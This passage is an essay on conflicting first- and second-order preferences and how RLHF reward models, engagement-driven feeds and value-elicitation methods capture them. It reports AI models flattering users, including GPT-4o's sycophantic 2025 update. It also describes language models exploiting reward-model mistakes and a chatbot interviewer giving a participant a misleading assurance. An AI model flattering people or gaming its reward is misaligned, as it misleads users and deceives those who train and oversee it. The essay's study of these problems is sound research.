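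Learning is harder to separate from a change of preference. A student who comes to understand a gamble may choose differently even though her preferences haven't changed. Benjamin and colleagues taught a randomly chosen half of their participants about probability before the first choices. Those students averaged 5.6 inconsistencies and the others 6.0, a difference small enough to be chance, so ignorance of probability was probably not the main cause of the inconsistencies. But students started the second session with fewer inconsistencies than the first, even when the sums of money were new, so they had learned something from the procedure. Giving everyone the same facts and some practice before recording their first choices would reduce the effect of learning.

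Regression to the mean can make people appear to have changed in the way they wanted when nobody has changed. Lücke and colleagues report that people who rate themselves low on a trait are the most likely to want more of it. Suppose everyone's usual extraversion is 3 on a five-point scale, but in any given week each person is equally likely to give a rating of 2, 3 or 4. Those who answer 2 say they want to be more extraverted, and the rest are content.

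| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to be more extraverted | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Content | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |

Between the first and second weeks, the people with the wish seem to gain 1 point and the others seem to lose half a point. The effect disappears when the change is measured from the second week onwards. A researcher can also compare people who gave the same first rating but differ in what they want. Hudson and colleagues did roughly this by adjusting for students' starting scores.

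Personality also changes whether or not people want it to. Traits are less stable than people think, according to *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, and people go on developing throughout their lives. A smoker's habits probably drift too. So the comparison with contented people matters even when the change is large and in the wanted direction.

### When the wish fails

As with the two heroin patients described earlier, success depends on the craving as well as the wish. The test can therefore rank people in the wrong order by the strength of their wish. If Maria has a strong wish to quit but a stronger craving, she goes on smoking, while a neighbour with a weak wish and an even weaker craving quits.

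Asking people how much they care about changing does not seem to solve this. Lücke and colleagues asked people how important and how feasible they thought their changes were, and neither answer consistently predicted who would change.

For every trait except openness, students in Hudson and colleagues' study who accepted more tasks than others but completed no more of them tended to move away from the trait they were working on. Failing repeatedly may have discouraged them, or a bad term may have caused both the failures and the change, so the result is not good evidence that they didn't want to change. Accepting a task is also weak evidence that they did, because the study required everyone to accept at least one a week.

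Success also depends on a good method. When Hudson and Fraley asked students in their first experiment to list ways of changing, many wrote vague things like "be more sociable", and the exercise didn't help. In the second, they coached students to plan specific steps, such as phoning a particular friend to arrange lunch, and those students changed more than students without coaching. Nothing suggests that the students in the first experiment had less desire to change.

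A researcher could use this to learn about some of the people who fail. Suppose she gives an effective treatment to a random half of the conflicted smokers and a random half of the contented ones, and gets these invented results.

| Smokers | Quit without treatment | Quit with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | 10% | 30% |
| Contented | 5% | 7% |

The treatment adds 20 percentage points among the conflicted smokers and only 2 among the contented. So about 20 in every 100 untreated conflicted smokers failed to quit but would have succeeded with help, most of them probably because they wished to lose their preference for smoking. Hirschman's criterion, read strictly, would have cast doubt on whether any of those 20 had this wish. Another 70 in 100 would have gone on smoking even with the treatment. They may want to lose their preference just as much, but their choices would not show it,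 with or without help.

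## What a model learns from raters whose wants conflict

A researcher who suspects that Maria would rather not want cigarettes can ask her, offer her a contract or follow her for a year. Companies that train AI systems on human judgements usually just show people two answers and ask which is better. Each reply records a single choice at a single time, and a researcher couldn't tell Maria from Anna with that kind of evidence.

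### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method (RLHF) into three steps. First, a company trains a language model until it can respond to questions. Second, it collects people's comparisons of answers and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

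Comparing answers in pairs is appealing because nobody has to define a good one. Most people couldn't say what makes a poem good, but they can pick the better of two. Some early projects also asked raters how much better the preferred answer was, on an eight-point scale, but used only the choice itself to fit the reward model.

Most reward models use a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

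P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a difference of 1.39 gives 80 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If people have compared the same two answers many times and A won a share P of the comparisons, the fitted difference is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

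The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying strength, which people's choices reflect imperfectly. If 20 per cent of choices go to the weaker answer, the formula treats them as noise, as if the raters' attention had slipped. It also implies that if A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 4 to 1, A should beat C by 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent of the time. Someone who judges by one standard in the morning and another in the afternoon may not choose in these proportions.

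### A flattering answer and a candid one

Suppose Maria asks an AI assistant what it thinks of her short story, and it gives her two answers. In one it calls the story wonderful, and in the other it points out that the ending doesn't work. Maria enjoys the first more, but she would like to be someone who prefers the second.

A company collects comparisons of such answers from many raters like her. The flattering answer wins 80 per cent of the time when they judge by what they enjoy, and 20 per cent when they judge by what they wish they enjoyed. The difference the model fits between the two answers depends on how often the raters judge each way.

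| Judgements based on enjoyment | Flattering answer wins | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

In the second row, for example, the flattering answer wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 of the comparisons, and ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49.

With an even split, the reward model gives both answers the same score, as it would if the raters didn't care whether an assistant flattered them. But these raters have strong first-order and second-order preferences about flattery, and the two conflict. The split may also vary with the setting, as Maria's rating of her morning cigarette did between the shop and the clinic.

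The third step of training can turn a modest majority into a near certainty. Companies usually penalise the language model for moving too far from where it started, and Lambert gives a formula for the best it can do under such a penalty. If the model wrote flattering and candid answers equally often before training, the odds of flattery afterwards are

e^(0.49 / β) to 1,

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the model flatters 62 per cent of the time, just as often as the raters chose flattery. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 134 to 1, so it flatters more than 99 per cent of the time. Maria would then hardly ever get the answer that she and the other raters picked in 38 per cent of comparisons.

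### Why more comparisons don't separate the levels

With 100 comparisons, the company knows the flattering answer's share of wins to within about 10 percentage points, and with 10,000, to within about 1 point. More comparisons can make it as sure as it likes that the share is 62 per cent, but many different groups of raters would produce that figure. The raters might be conflicted people who judge by enjoyment 70 per cent of the time, people with no conflict who slightly prefer flattery, or a mix in which 62 per cent always choose flattery and the rest never do.

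Asking each rater twice, about two different stories, would help a little. If everyone sticks to one level for the whole session, the flattering answer wins both times with probability

0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.46,

compared with 0.62² ≈ 0.38 if all the raters had the same mild preference. So the company could tell that it had a mixture. But it would see the same pattern if 70 per cent of the raters were like Anna, content to enjoy flattery, and 30 per cent were plain-spoken people who couldn't stand it. Neither group has a conflict. And if Maria switches levels at random between one story and the next, the figure falls back to 0.38 and the mixture disappears from view.

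*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats conflict between raters as a case of "hidden context", anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data. It proves that standard methods combine judgements from different hidden contexts using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

This has an odd consequence for Maria. Suppose raters also see a third answer, which is candid but rude. They enjoy the flattering answer most, then the candid one, then the rude one, but they wish they enjoyed the candid answer most, then the rude one, then the flattering one. If 60 per cent of judgements come from what raters enjoy, the rest come from what they wish they enjoyed, and there is no noise, the results are as follows.

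| Answer | Against flattering | Against candid | Against rude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Candid | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rude | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The candid answer now gets the highest score, although the flattering one beats it head to head. Without the rude answer, the flattering one would have come first. The other answers the company happened to include can therefore affect which of Maria's two levels of preference prevails.

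*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The company could tell from a wide range that raters were judging flattery differently, but not whether the low scores came from Maria's wishes or somebody else's tastes.

To find that out, the company needs different data. It could ask each rater which answer she likes better and also which she would like to like better, then fit a separate reward model to each set of replies. In the example, the two models would give differences of 1.39 and −1.39. The second question would be open to the errors that affect any question about wishes, such as Anna giving a respectable reply, but the company would know which question each reply was about. Lambert cites Hirschman for the view that people have preferences over their own preferences, and writes in *The Nature of Preferences*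 that this view is "not reflected in the RLHF process".

### Feeds that learn from what people do

Social media companies faced a similar problem before chatbots became popular. Their ranking algorithms learn from clicks, replies and viewing time instead of comparisons, but these choices too might come from either first-order or second-order preferences.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the companies to a party host who has to decide whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. To keep greed out of the argument, they assume the company wants only to make its users better off but can see only how long they stay.

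In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2" share control of the user. After each video, system 1 may carry on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stop. Each video is worth v to system 2 while it is still interested and nothing afterwards, and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each one, system 2 stays interested with probability q, and system 1 carries on regardless with probability p. On average, the user watches

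1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

videos, and her net gain, as judged by system 2, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second term in each formula covers the videos she watches past the point where she would rather have stopped. Here is how a few changes would affect a user with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Videos on offer | p | q | Number watched | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 4/5 | 5 | 5 |
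| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 6 |
| Harder to stop watching | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop watching | 5/6 | 4/5 | 10 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the company sees the same increase from 5 videos to 6, but the user is better off in one case and worse off in the other. In the last row she watches twice as many videos as at the start and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only how hard its videos are to stop watching, the choice that maximises viewing always leaves the user with a net gain of zero. The company's figures will keep improving up to that point, but if it makes the videos any harder to stop watching, system 2 will judge that a visit isn't worth it and she will quit altogether.

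A user can try to correct the algorithm herself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works but tends to let other music play for longer. If she uses the service whenever she likes, nothing in her behavior leads the algorithm to offer the calm music. She has to stay away some of the time to teach it what she wants.

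System 2 in these models has a first-order preference about how much to watch, just as the smoker who turns down a cigarette at midnight has a first-order preference about smoking. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones, but their argument about the company's data doesn't depend on that assumption. We can't tell from viewing time which system was in charge, whichever one's preferences we treat as the user's.

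In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

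Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent tweets, even though the algorithm made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's own experiments. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it picked were much angrier, and its tweets in general made users feel worse about their political opponents.

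Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets in each user's feed by what the user had asked for. This made the feed less angry and less partisan, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to replace the ones it removed.

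For political tweets, at least, what people respond to differs from what they say they want to see. But wanting to see a tweet is still a first-order preference. Someone may ask for more attacks on the other party and also wish she didn't enjoy them, and nobody asked the 806 users whether they had such wishes.

### Whether people reward flattery

Chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts warrant, comes closer to Maria's short story. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic assistant or one that wasn't. Those with the sycophantic assistant came away 25 per cent surer that they had been in the right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality,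 trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

People seem to know what they are choosing. In an experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was picked by 54.6 per cent of them. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

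People seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one AI model different instructions about how far to agree with users. When a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer, an "objective" version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent and a very sycophantic one 8.7 per cent. Across two studies, about 400 people discussed policy with one of the versions or had it comment on their emails. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

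In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about money, fairness and other matters, some with advice from an AI model. The ordinary model already raised more points in favour of what a person was inclined to do than against it. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter people about as much as people like. Despite its bias, the ordinary model's advice moved people with opposite inclinations closer together, perhaps because users allowed for the flattery and still learned something.

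These experiments measure what users like, which may differ from what raters reward. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the comparisons themselves, using an AI grader to score how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable |
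|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they had made the request | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third.

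The more agreeable answer often deserved to win, because the user was right. But on moral and personal questions where the user was wrong, raters in Chatbot Arena still preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the result depends on who the raters are and what they take their task to be. Someone voting for a favourite chatbot may be judging by enjoyment, while someone taking part in a study of values may be thinking about what an assistant ought to say.

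They also found a source of sycophancy unrelated to raters. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

None of these studies asked people which answers they wished they preferred. We would see a win rate of 59 per cent if Maria and the other raters judged by enjoyment 65 per cent of the time, but also if nobody had a conflict and most people slightly preferred to be agreed with. Naveed and Fain contrast their ratings with an earlier international survey in which people asked for truthfulness more than any other quality in AI. But those were different people answering a general question, and someone can value truthfulness and still find a particular assistant rude.

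The best evidence of a second-order conflict is anecdotal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who says that an assistant's flattery does people no good, but that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it". Other users stopped using AI for emotional matters. If people like them leave, a company that learns from its users' ratings will get fewer and fewer ratings from those who object to flattery.

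*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar puzzle in feedback from users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, who gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This could be a weakness of relying on short-term preferences, or people may have a lasting wish to let something else decide. Maria and Anna would both have given a thumbs-up, though the first explanation fits Maria and the second fits Anna.

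### How far the usual practice can be defended

Raters are often supposed to follow instructions rather than say what they enjoy. According to Lambert, a company that buys comparisons first agrees on detailed written instructions with the firm that supplies the raters. If the instructions say that an accurate answer beats a pleasant one, Maria can follow them however she feels about flattery, just as a teacher can fail an essay that made her laugh. The reward model then learns the standard in the instructions, so Maria's conflict does no harm.

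This is a good defence when the instructions cover the case and raters follow them. But Lambert says companies often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters. He also leaves open whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values. Even when the instructions work, the model learns what the company thinks people should prefer. Maria may agree with the company about flattery but disagree about much else.

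A company could also have Maria compare answers about a stranger's story, since she has little reason to enjoy praise for someone else's work. Lambert mentions separating the person who writes a request from the person who judges the answers as a way to avoid sycophancy. But this is hard to do in a long conversation, where someone has to choose an answer before the next question. It also replaces the writer's first- and second-order preferences with a stranger's opinion of what is good for the writer.

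Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to tell the judge what to value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. Training with judges told to emphasise these qualities produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with judges told to play them down.

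Many requests involve no conflict, which is another point in favour of current practice. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula wants one that works, and doesn't wish she wanted something else. Companies can often check mathematics and code automatically, without human judgement. A reward model scores each answer in light of the request, so raters' mixed feelings about praise need not affect its scores for spreadsheet formulas. But the separation isn't perfect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if raters reward agreement with users who are right, the model may learn to agree with users in general. People also do have mixed feelings about what they want to hear when they ask for personal advice, which is one of the most common uses of AI.

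Lambert defends the Bradley–Terry formula as "a useful approximation of human preferences" that often works well, but accepts that a single score can't capture everything people care about. The approximation is probably good enough for choosing between a clear answer and a muddled one.

A reward model is an approximation, and it becomes less useful the harder a company trains a language model against it. Lambert describes how the language model's score can keep rising while its answers get worse, because it has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A company can usually catch this by asking people to judge the new answers. But if the mistake comes from raters mixing first- and second-order preferences, the people checking the answers will probably make it too.

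Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts that when a user claimed to be a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

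Written instructions did not help. Users get none when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI told its testers to look at tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had liked it, then withdrew it after complaints.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who enjoy an answer at first but later regret it. It would do less for Maria if, a year from now, she still enjoyed being told that her stories were wonderful and still wished she didn't enjoy it.

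## Collecting people's considered values for AI systems

Raters' choices can mix what they enjoy with what they wish they enjoyed, so some researchers have tried to collect people's considered values separately. Older proposals have a computer work out what people would want if they reflected. In newer ones, people reflect for themselves, usually while answering questions from an AI model.

### Predicting what people would want

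*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a future superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people were better informed, thought more clearly and had become more like the people they hope to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

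The proposal also covers second-order preferences. "We may want things we don't want to want," Yudkowsky writes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to stop hating people. It predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it leaves the killing out of his volition.

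This procedure starts with a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI predicts how each person's wishes would develop, including through contact with other people, and looks for wishes that many people would strongly agree on. It gives a prediction less weight if the person's wishes could develop in many different ways, contradict each other, or would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. It also requires more agreement to bring something about than to prevent something. If the predictions are too chaotic, it should stop and call a programmer.

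Yudkowsky describes the central step, in which the AI derives Fred's volition from a model of his mind, as "something complicated". The essay therefore defines what to measure more than how to measure it. He also warns people against trying to derive each other's volitions this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he says, Fred's friends should take his word for it.

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, proposed a more explicit calculation in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. The AI lists statements that a person might accept, such as "I like eating bacon", and weights each from 0 to 100 by how strongly she accepts it. It also scores how far each statement endorses an outcome or another statement, from −1 to 1. Here are some invented figures for Maria.

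| Statement | Weight | What it endorses |
|---|---|---|
| I like smoking | 60 | Smoking (+1) |
| I want healthy lungs | 50 | Abstaining (+1) |
| I don't want to like smoking | 40 | "I like smoking" (−1) |

Without the last statement, Maria's wish, smoking would win by 60 to 50. The AI includes her wish by putting the statements in every possible order and letting each one change only the weights of later statements. Her wish comes before her liking for smoking in half of the orders and reduces its weight to 60 − 40 = 20, while in the other half the liking keeps its weight of 60. The average is 40, so abstaining wins by 50 to 40. If her wish had a weight of only 10, the average would be 55 and smoking would win.

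The method's result depends partly on how the AI divides Maria's opinions into statements. Weights can't fall below zero, so a single wish, even with a weight of 100, would reduce the average only to (60 + 0) / 2 = 30. If the AI listed the same wish twice in different words, each with a weight of 100, her liking would keep its weight only when it came before both versions. That happens in a third of the orders, so the average would fall to 20.

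Armstrong wanted an adequate method rather than an elegant one, and let people's views about the method change it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes a later version in which the AI sorts preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level.

The weights are hard to find when someone has no opinion yet. In Armstrong's example, a person who has never thought about liposuction may oppose it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by" and favour it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong proposes averaging the opinions she would form in futures where nobody unduly influences her, but he leaves open how to define those futures. He also expects some people to reject whatever values the AI calculates for them because they don't like being told what they want.

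### Drawing out a value in an interview

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people to reflect for themselves on specific situations. The result is a *moral graph*, a network in which arrows point from each value to the values that participants consider wiser. A company could then train a model to follow the values judged wisest for each situation, instead of training it to give the answers that raters prefer.

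They take their definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that someone uses to make choices and that matters to her for more than practical reasons. If she is choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend in, she may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because intimacy is part of what she cherishes about the friendship.

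Participants first say how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asks what they pay attention to when they make similar choices. If they answer with a slogan, it asks what good the slogan is meant to protect. It can also ask about an experience from their lives or about someone they admire. Finally, it writes a "values card" with a title and a list of things to pay attention to, and participants can correct the card.

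One of the requests came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. A participant replied that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the chatbot questioned her, the participant recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

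The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians, since she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her that the card would guide ChatGPT only when it talked to her. She accepted it, but repeated that it was for "fellow Christians". The interview uncovered more than her slogan, but left out a condition she cared about. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the moral graph is meant to combine people's values into a guide for a model that everyone uses.

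### Asking whether someone became wiser

Participants then compare values. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first may clarify what was important about the second, or balance it against other things that matter.

A parent whose son won't do his homework might first try to inspire discipline and later try to spark his curiosity. Participants thought this parent had become wiser, because both values aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity is a better way to get it. They did not think a parent who moved from curiosity to a healthy family environment had become wiser, because that parent had just turned to something else that mattered.

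People would find it hard to apply this definition to two cards side by side, so GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most participants who judge a move say yes, the researchers add an arrow.

They rank the values with PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values lead to it. Suppose participants consider how to respond to Maria's short story. They agree that moving from praising the writer to telling her the truth makes a person wiser, and so does moving from telling her the truth to helping her see the problem herself. With the usual settings, each value starts with 0.15 and receives 85 per cent of the score of the value that leads to it:

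praise: 0.15

truth: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.28

helping her see: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39

Truth and helping the writer see each have one arrow pointing to them, but helping her see scores higher because its arrow comes from truth, which is itself an improvement on praise. This assumes that if moving from praise to truth makes someone wiser, and so does moving from truth to helping the writer see, then moving from praise to helping her see does too. Klingefjord and colleagues think this holds for at least one extra step but want more evidence.

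### What 500 Americans produced

In the trial, 500 people chosen to match the American population by age, sex and political affiliation answered one of three requests. One was the abortion question, and the others were about a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework and the weapons used by the rioters of January 6th. Half finished within 15 minutes. Their graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended the interview with a values card, and 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well. People who had started with ideological answers were just as likely to say their values expressed what they cared about. About 70 per cent said they learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they gained respect for the other participants. These ratings were higher than in two comparison studies of 300 people each, in which participants proposed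 and voted on short rules for a chatbot.

Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether the graph would favor the views of people with relevant experience. They found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is promising, but only about 13 of the 60 people had expressed the value.

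When participants picked values that would be wise to apply to their request, they chose 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that request and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other requests. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But the cards may fit a question about abortion and a question about homework equally well just because they are vague.

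### Does the moral graph measure second-order preferences?

The question about the stories comes close to asking for a second-order preference, because a value shapes what someone prefers and participants judge whether a different value would be better to have. But they judge this for a fictional person, and they are asked which value is wiser rather than which they would like to have. Maria could agree that people who welcome criticism are wiser and still be happy not to be one of them. As with Sen's moral metaranking, participants who approve of a value may be giving an opinion about what is best without wanting to change.

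In a follow-up question, the researchers showed participants their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that theirs was in a fair position. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe what appears to be the same result as showing that people with a "less wise" value endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. These are different claims, because someone can think their value is ranked fairly without wanting to adopt the one ranked above it.

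The stories may also have persuaded people, a possibility that Klingefjord and colleagues accept. They instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. The graph contained only one small loop, which suggests that people's judgements were consistent, but the same pattern could appear if GPT-4 always wrote stories that led towards values it was biased towards.

Reversed stories would help separate these explanations, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules did. Half the participants could read about someone who moves from praise to truth, and the other half an equally well-written story about someone who moves from truth to praise. If 65 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second said the person had become wiser, a majority vote would point the arrow whichever way the story went. If the figures were 80 and 15 per cent, the arrow would probably reflect what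 people thought of the values.

The trial also can't show whether anyone's choices changed. Many participants said the interview clarified what was important to them, but the researchers didn't record their choices beforehand or track them afterwards. The card would have captured more than a temporary, thoughtful mood if people's choices between AI answers moved towards the value on their card and stayed there, while people who weren't interviewed showed no similar shift.

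### What followed the trial

In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on a moral graph and didn't know whether users would like such a model. They work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, whose project page, *Research Applications*, lists a larger "synthetic" graph for training an open-source model as funded and in progress. If an AI model supplies the values for such a graph, the institute will have to check that people recognise those values as their own.

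The three have since joined a larger group with wider aims. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) use the moral graph as an example of a "thick" model of value, one that records why people value something and how their values fit together. If a user asked about healthy living, an assistant with such a model might find out that she wants to enjoy moving about, rather than assume she wants the best possible blood tests. Edelman and colleagues also suggest that an AI intermediary could negotiate for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much they improve users' lives by the users' own standards. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

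Other researchers have used conversation to elicit values from individuals. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is based on the view that people often form preferences only when they think about a new situation, so it uses a language model to guide each user through a reflective dialogue about how an AI system should behave. This should produce more considered answers than a quick comparison, but the model may influence the preferences that people form during the dialogue.

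In *AI and My Values* (2026), an AI model chatted with people and then charted their values. In a 90-minute interview, each person compared the AI's chart with an "anti" version and a manually produced one before learning which was which. This is a useful check because people often accept flattering descriptions of themselves, so agreeing with one chart is weak evidence that it is accurate, and preferring it to its opposite is better evidence. To test second-order preferences this way, researchers would need separate charts for the values people have and the values they would like to have.

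### Whether preferences are the right thing to collect

Some critics think preferences are the wrong starting point for AI alignment. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) observes that developers tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values, while philosophers increasingly doubt that they are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences only stand in for values, norms and reasons, and can't themselves be the goal.

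*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarizes the view that raters judge whether an answer is good of its kind. A rater who compares two responses to Maria's story, for example, judges them by the standards for good feedback on a story. On this view, a company that trains a model on these ratings aligns it with those standards, not with Maria's first-order or second-order preferences.

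A practical advantage of this is that a writing teacher can say what makes feedback good without knowing whether Maria wishes she enjoyed criticism. Watson similarly thought people could ask whether an action was worth taking without consulting their desires about desires. But teachers disagree about feedback, and they disagree much more about how to advise a girl considering an abortion, so someone has to decide which standard applies.

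Edelman and colleagues add that preferences leave out the reasons behind them. A woman who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or under pressure from her family, and her ranking is the same in both cases. They don't think purifying preferences or consulting second-order ones solves the problem, because both depend on judgements from outside the theory, such as what counts as full information.

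They also point out that nobody can ask about every possible pair of options. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to know to ask about telling the truth when lying would be kinder, which requires already having some idea of what integrity is.

There is a good reply to this objection, at least for second-order preferences. When Maria says she would rather not want cigarettes, she supplies the standard herself. An interviewer can record her wish without a theory of human flourishing, and needs one only to decide that the wish should prevail. The interviewer has to choose the questions, as in any survey, but Maria can still give an answer that nobody expected.

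The moral graph also relies on preferences, because participants state preferences about values when they revise a card until they are satisfied with it and vote on which changes make people wiser. A ranking can also cover reasons, since people can prefer being honest out of respect to being honest out of fear. Edelman and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but say it would require an impractical number of options. Their objection is fair, since the number of metarankings grew quickly even when Maria had only three things to rank. An interviewer should therefore ask for both reasons and rankings, and use each to check the other.

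### When the AI changes what people want

All of these procedures face a harder problem if the AI can change the values it is supposed to learn. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, a single discussion with a sycophantic assistant left people less willing to make amends after a conflict. An assistant that someone talks to every day has many more opportunities to influence what they value.

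*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a mathematical framework for the problem. Researchers usually describe an AI system's decisions with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function represents what a person wants, and it normally stays fixed. The new framework uses a family of reward functions instead, one for each set of preferences, θ, that the person might come to have. The same step can then receive different scores:

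R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′).

Here s is the situation before the action a, and s′ is the situation after it.

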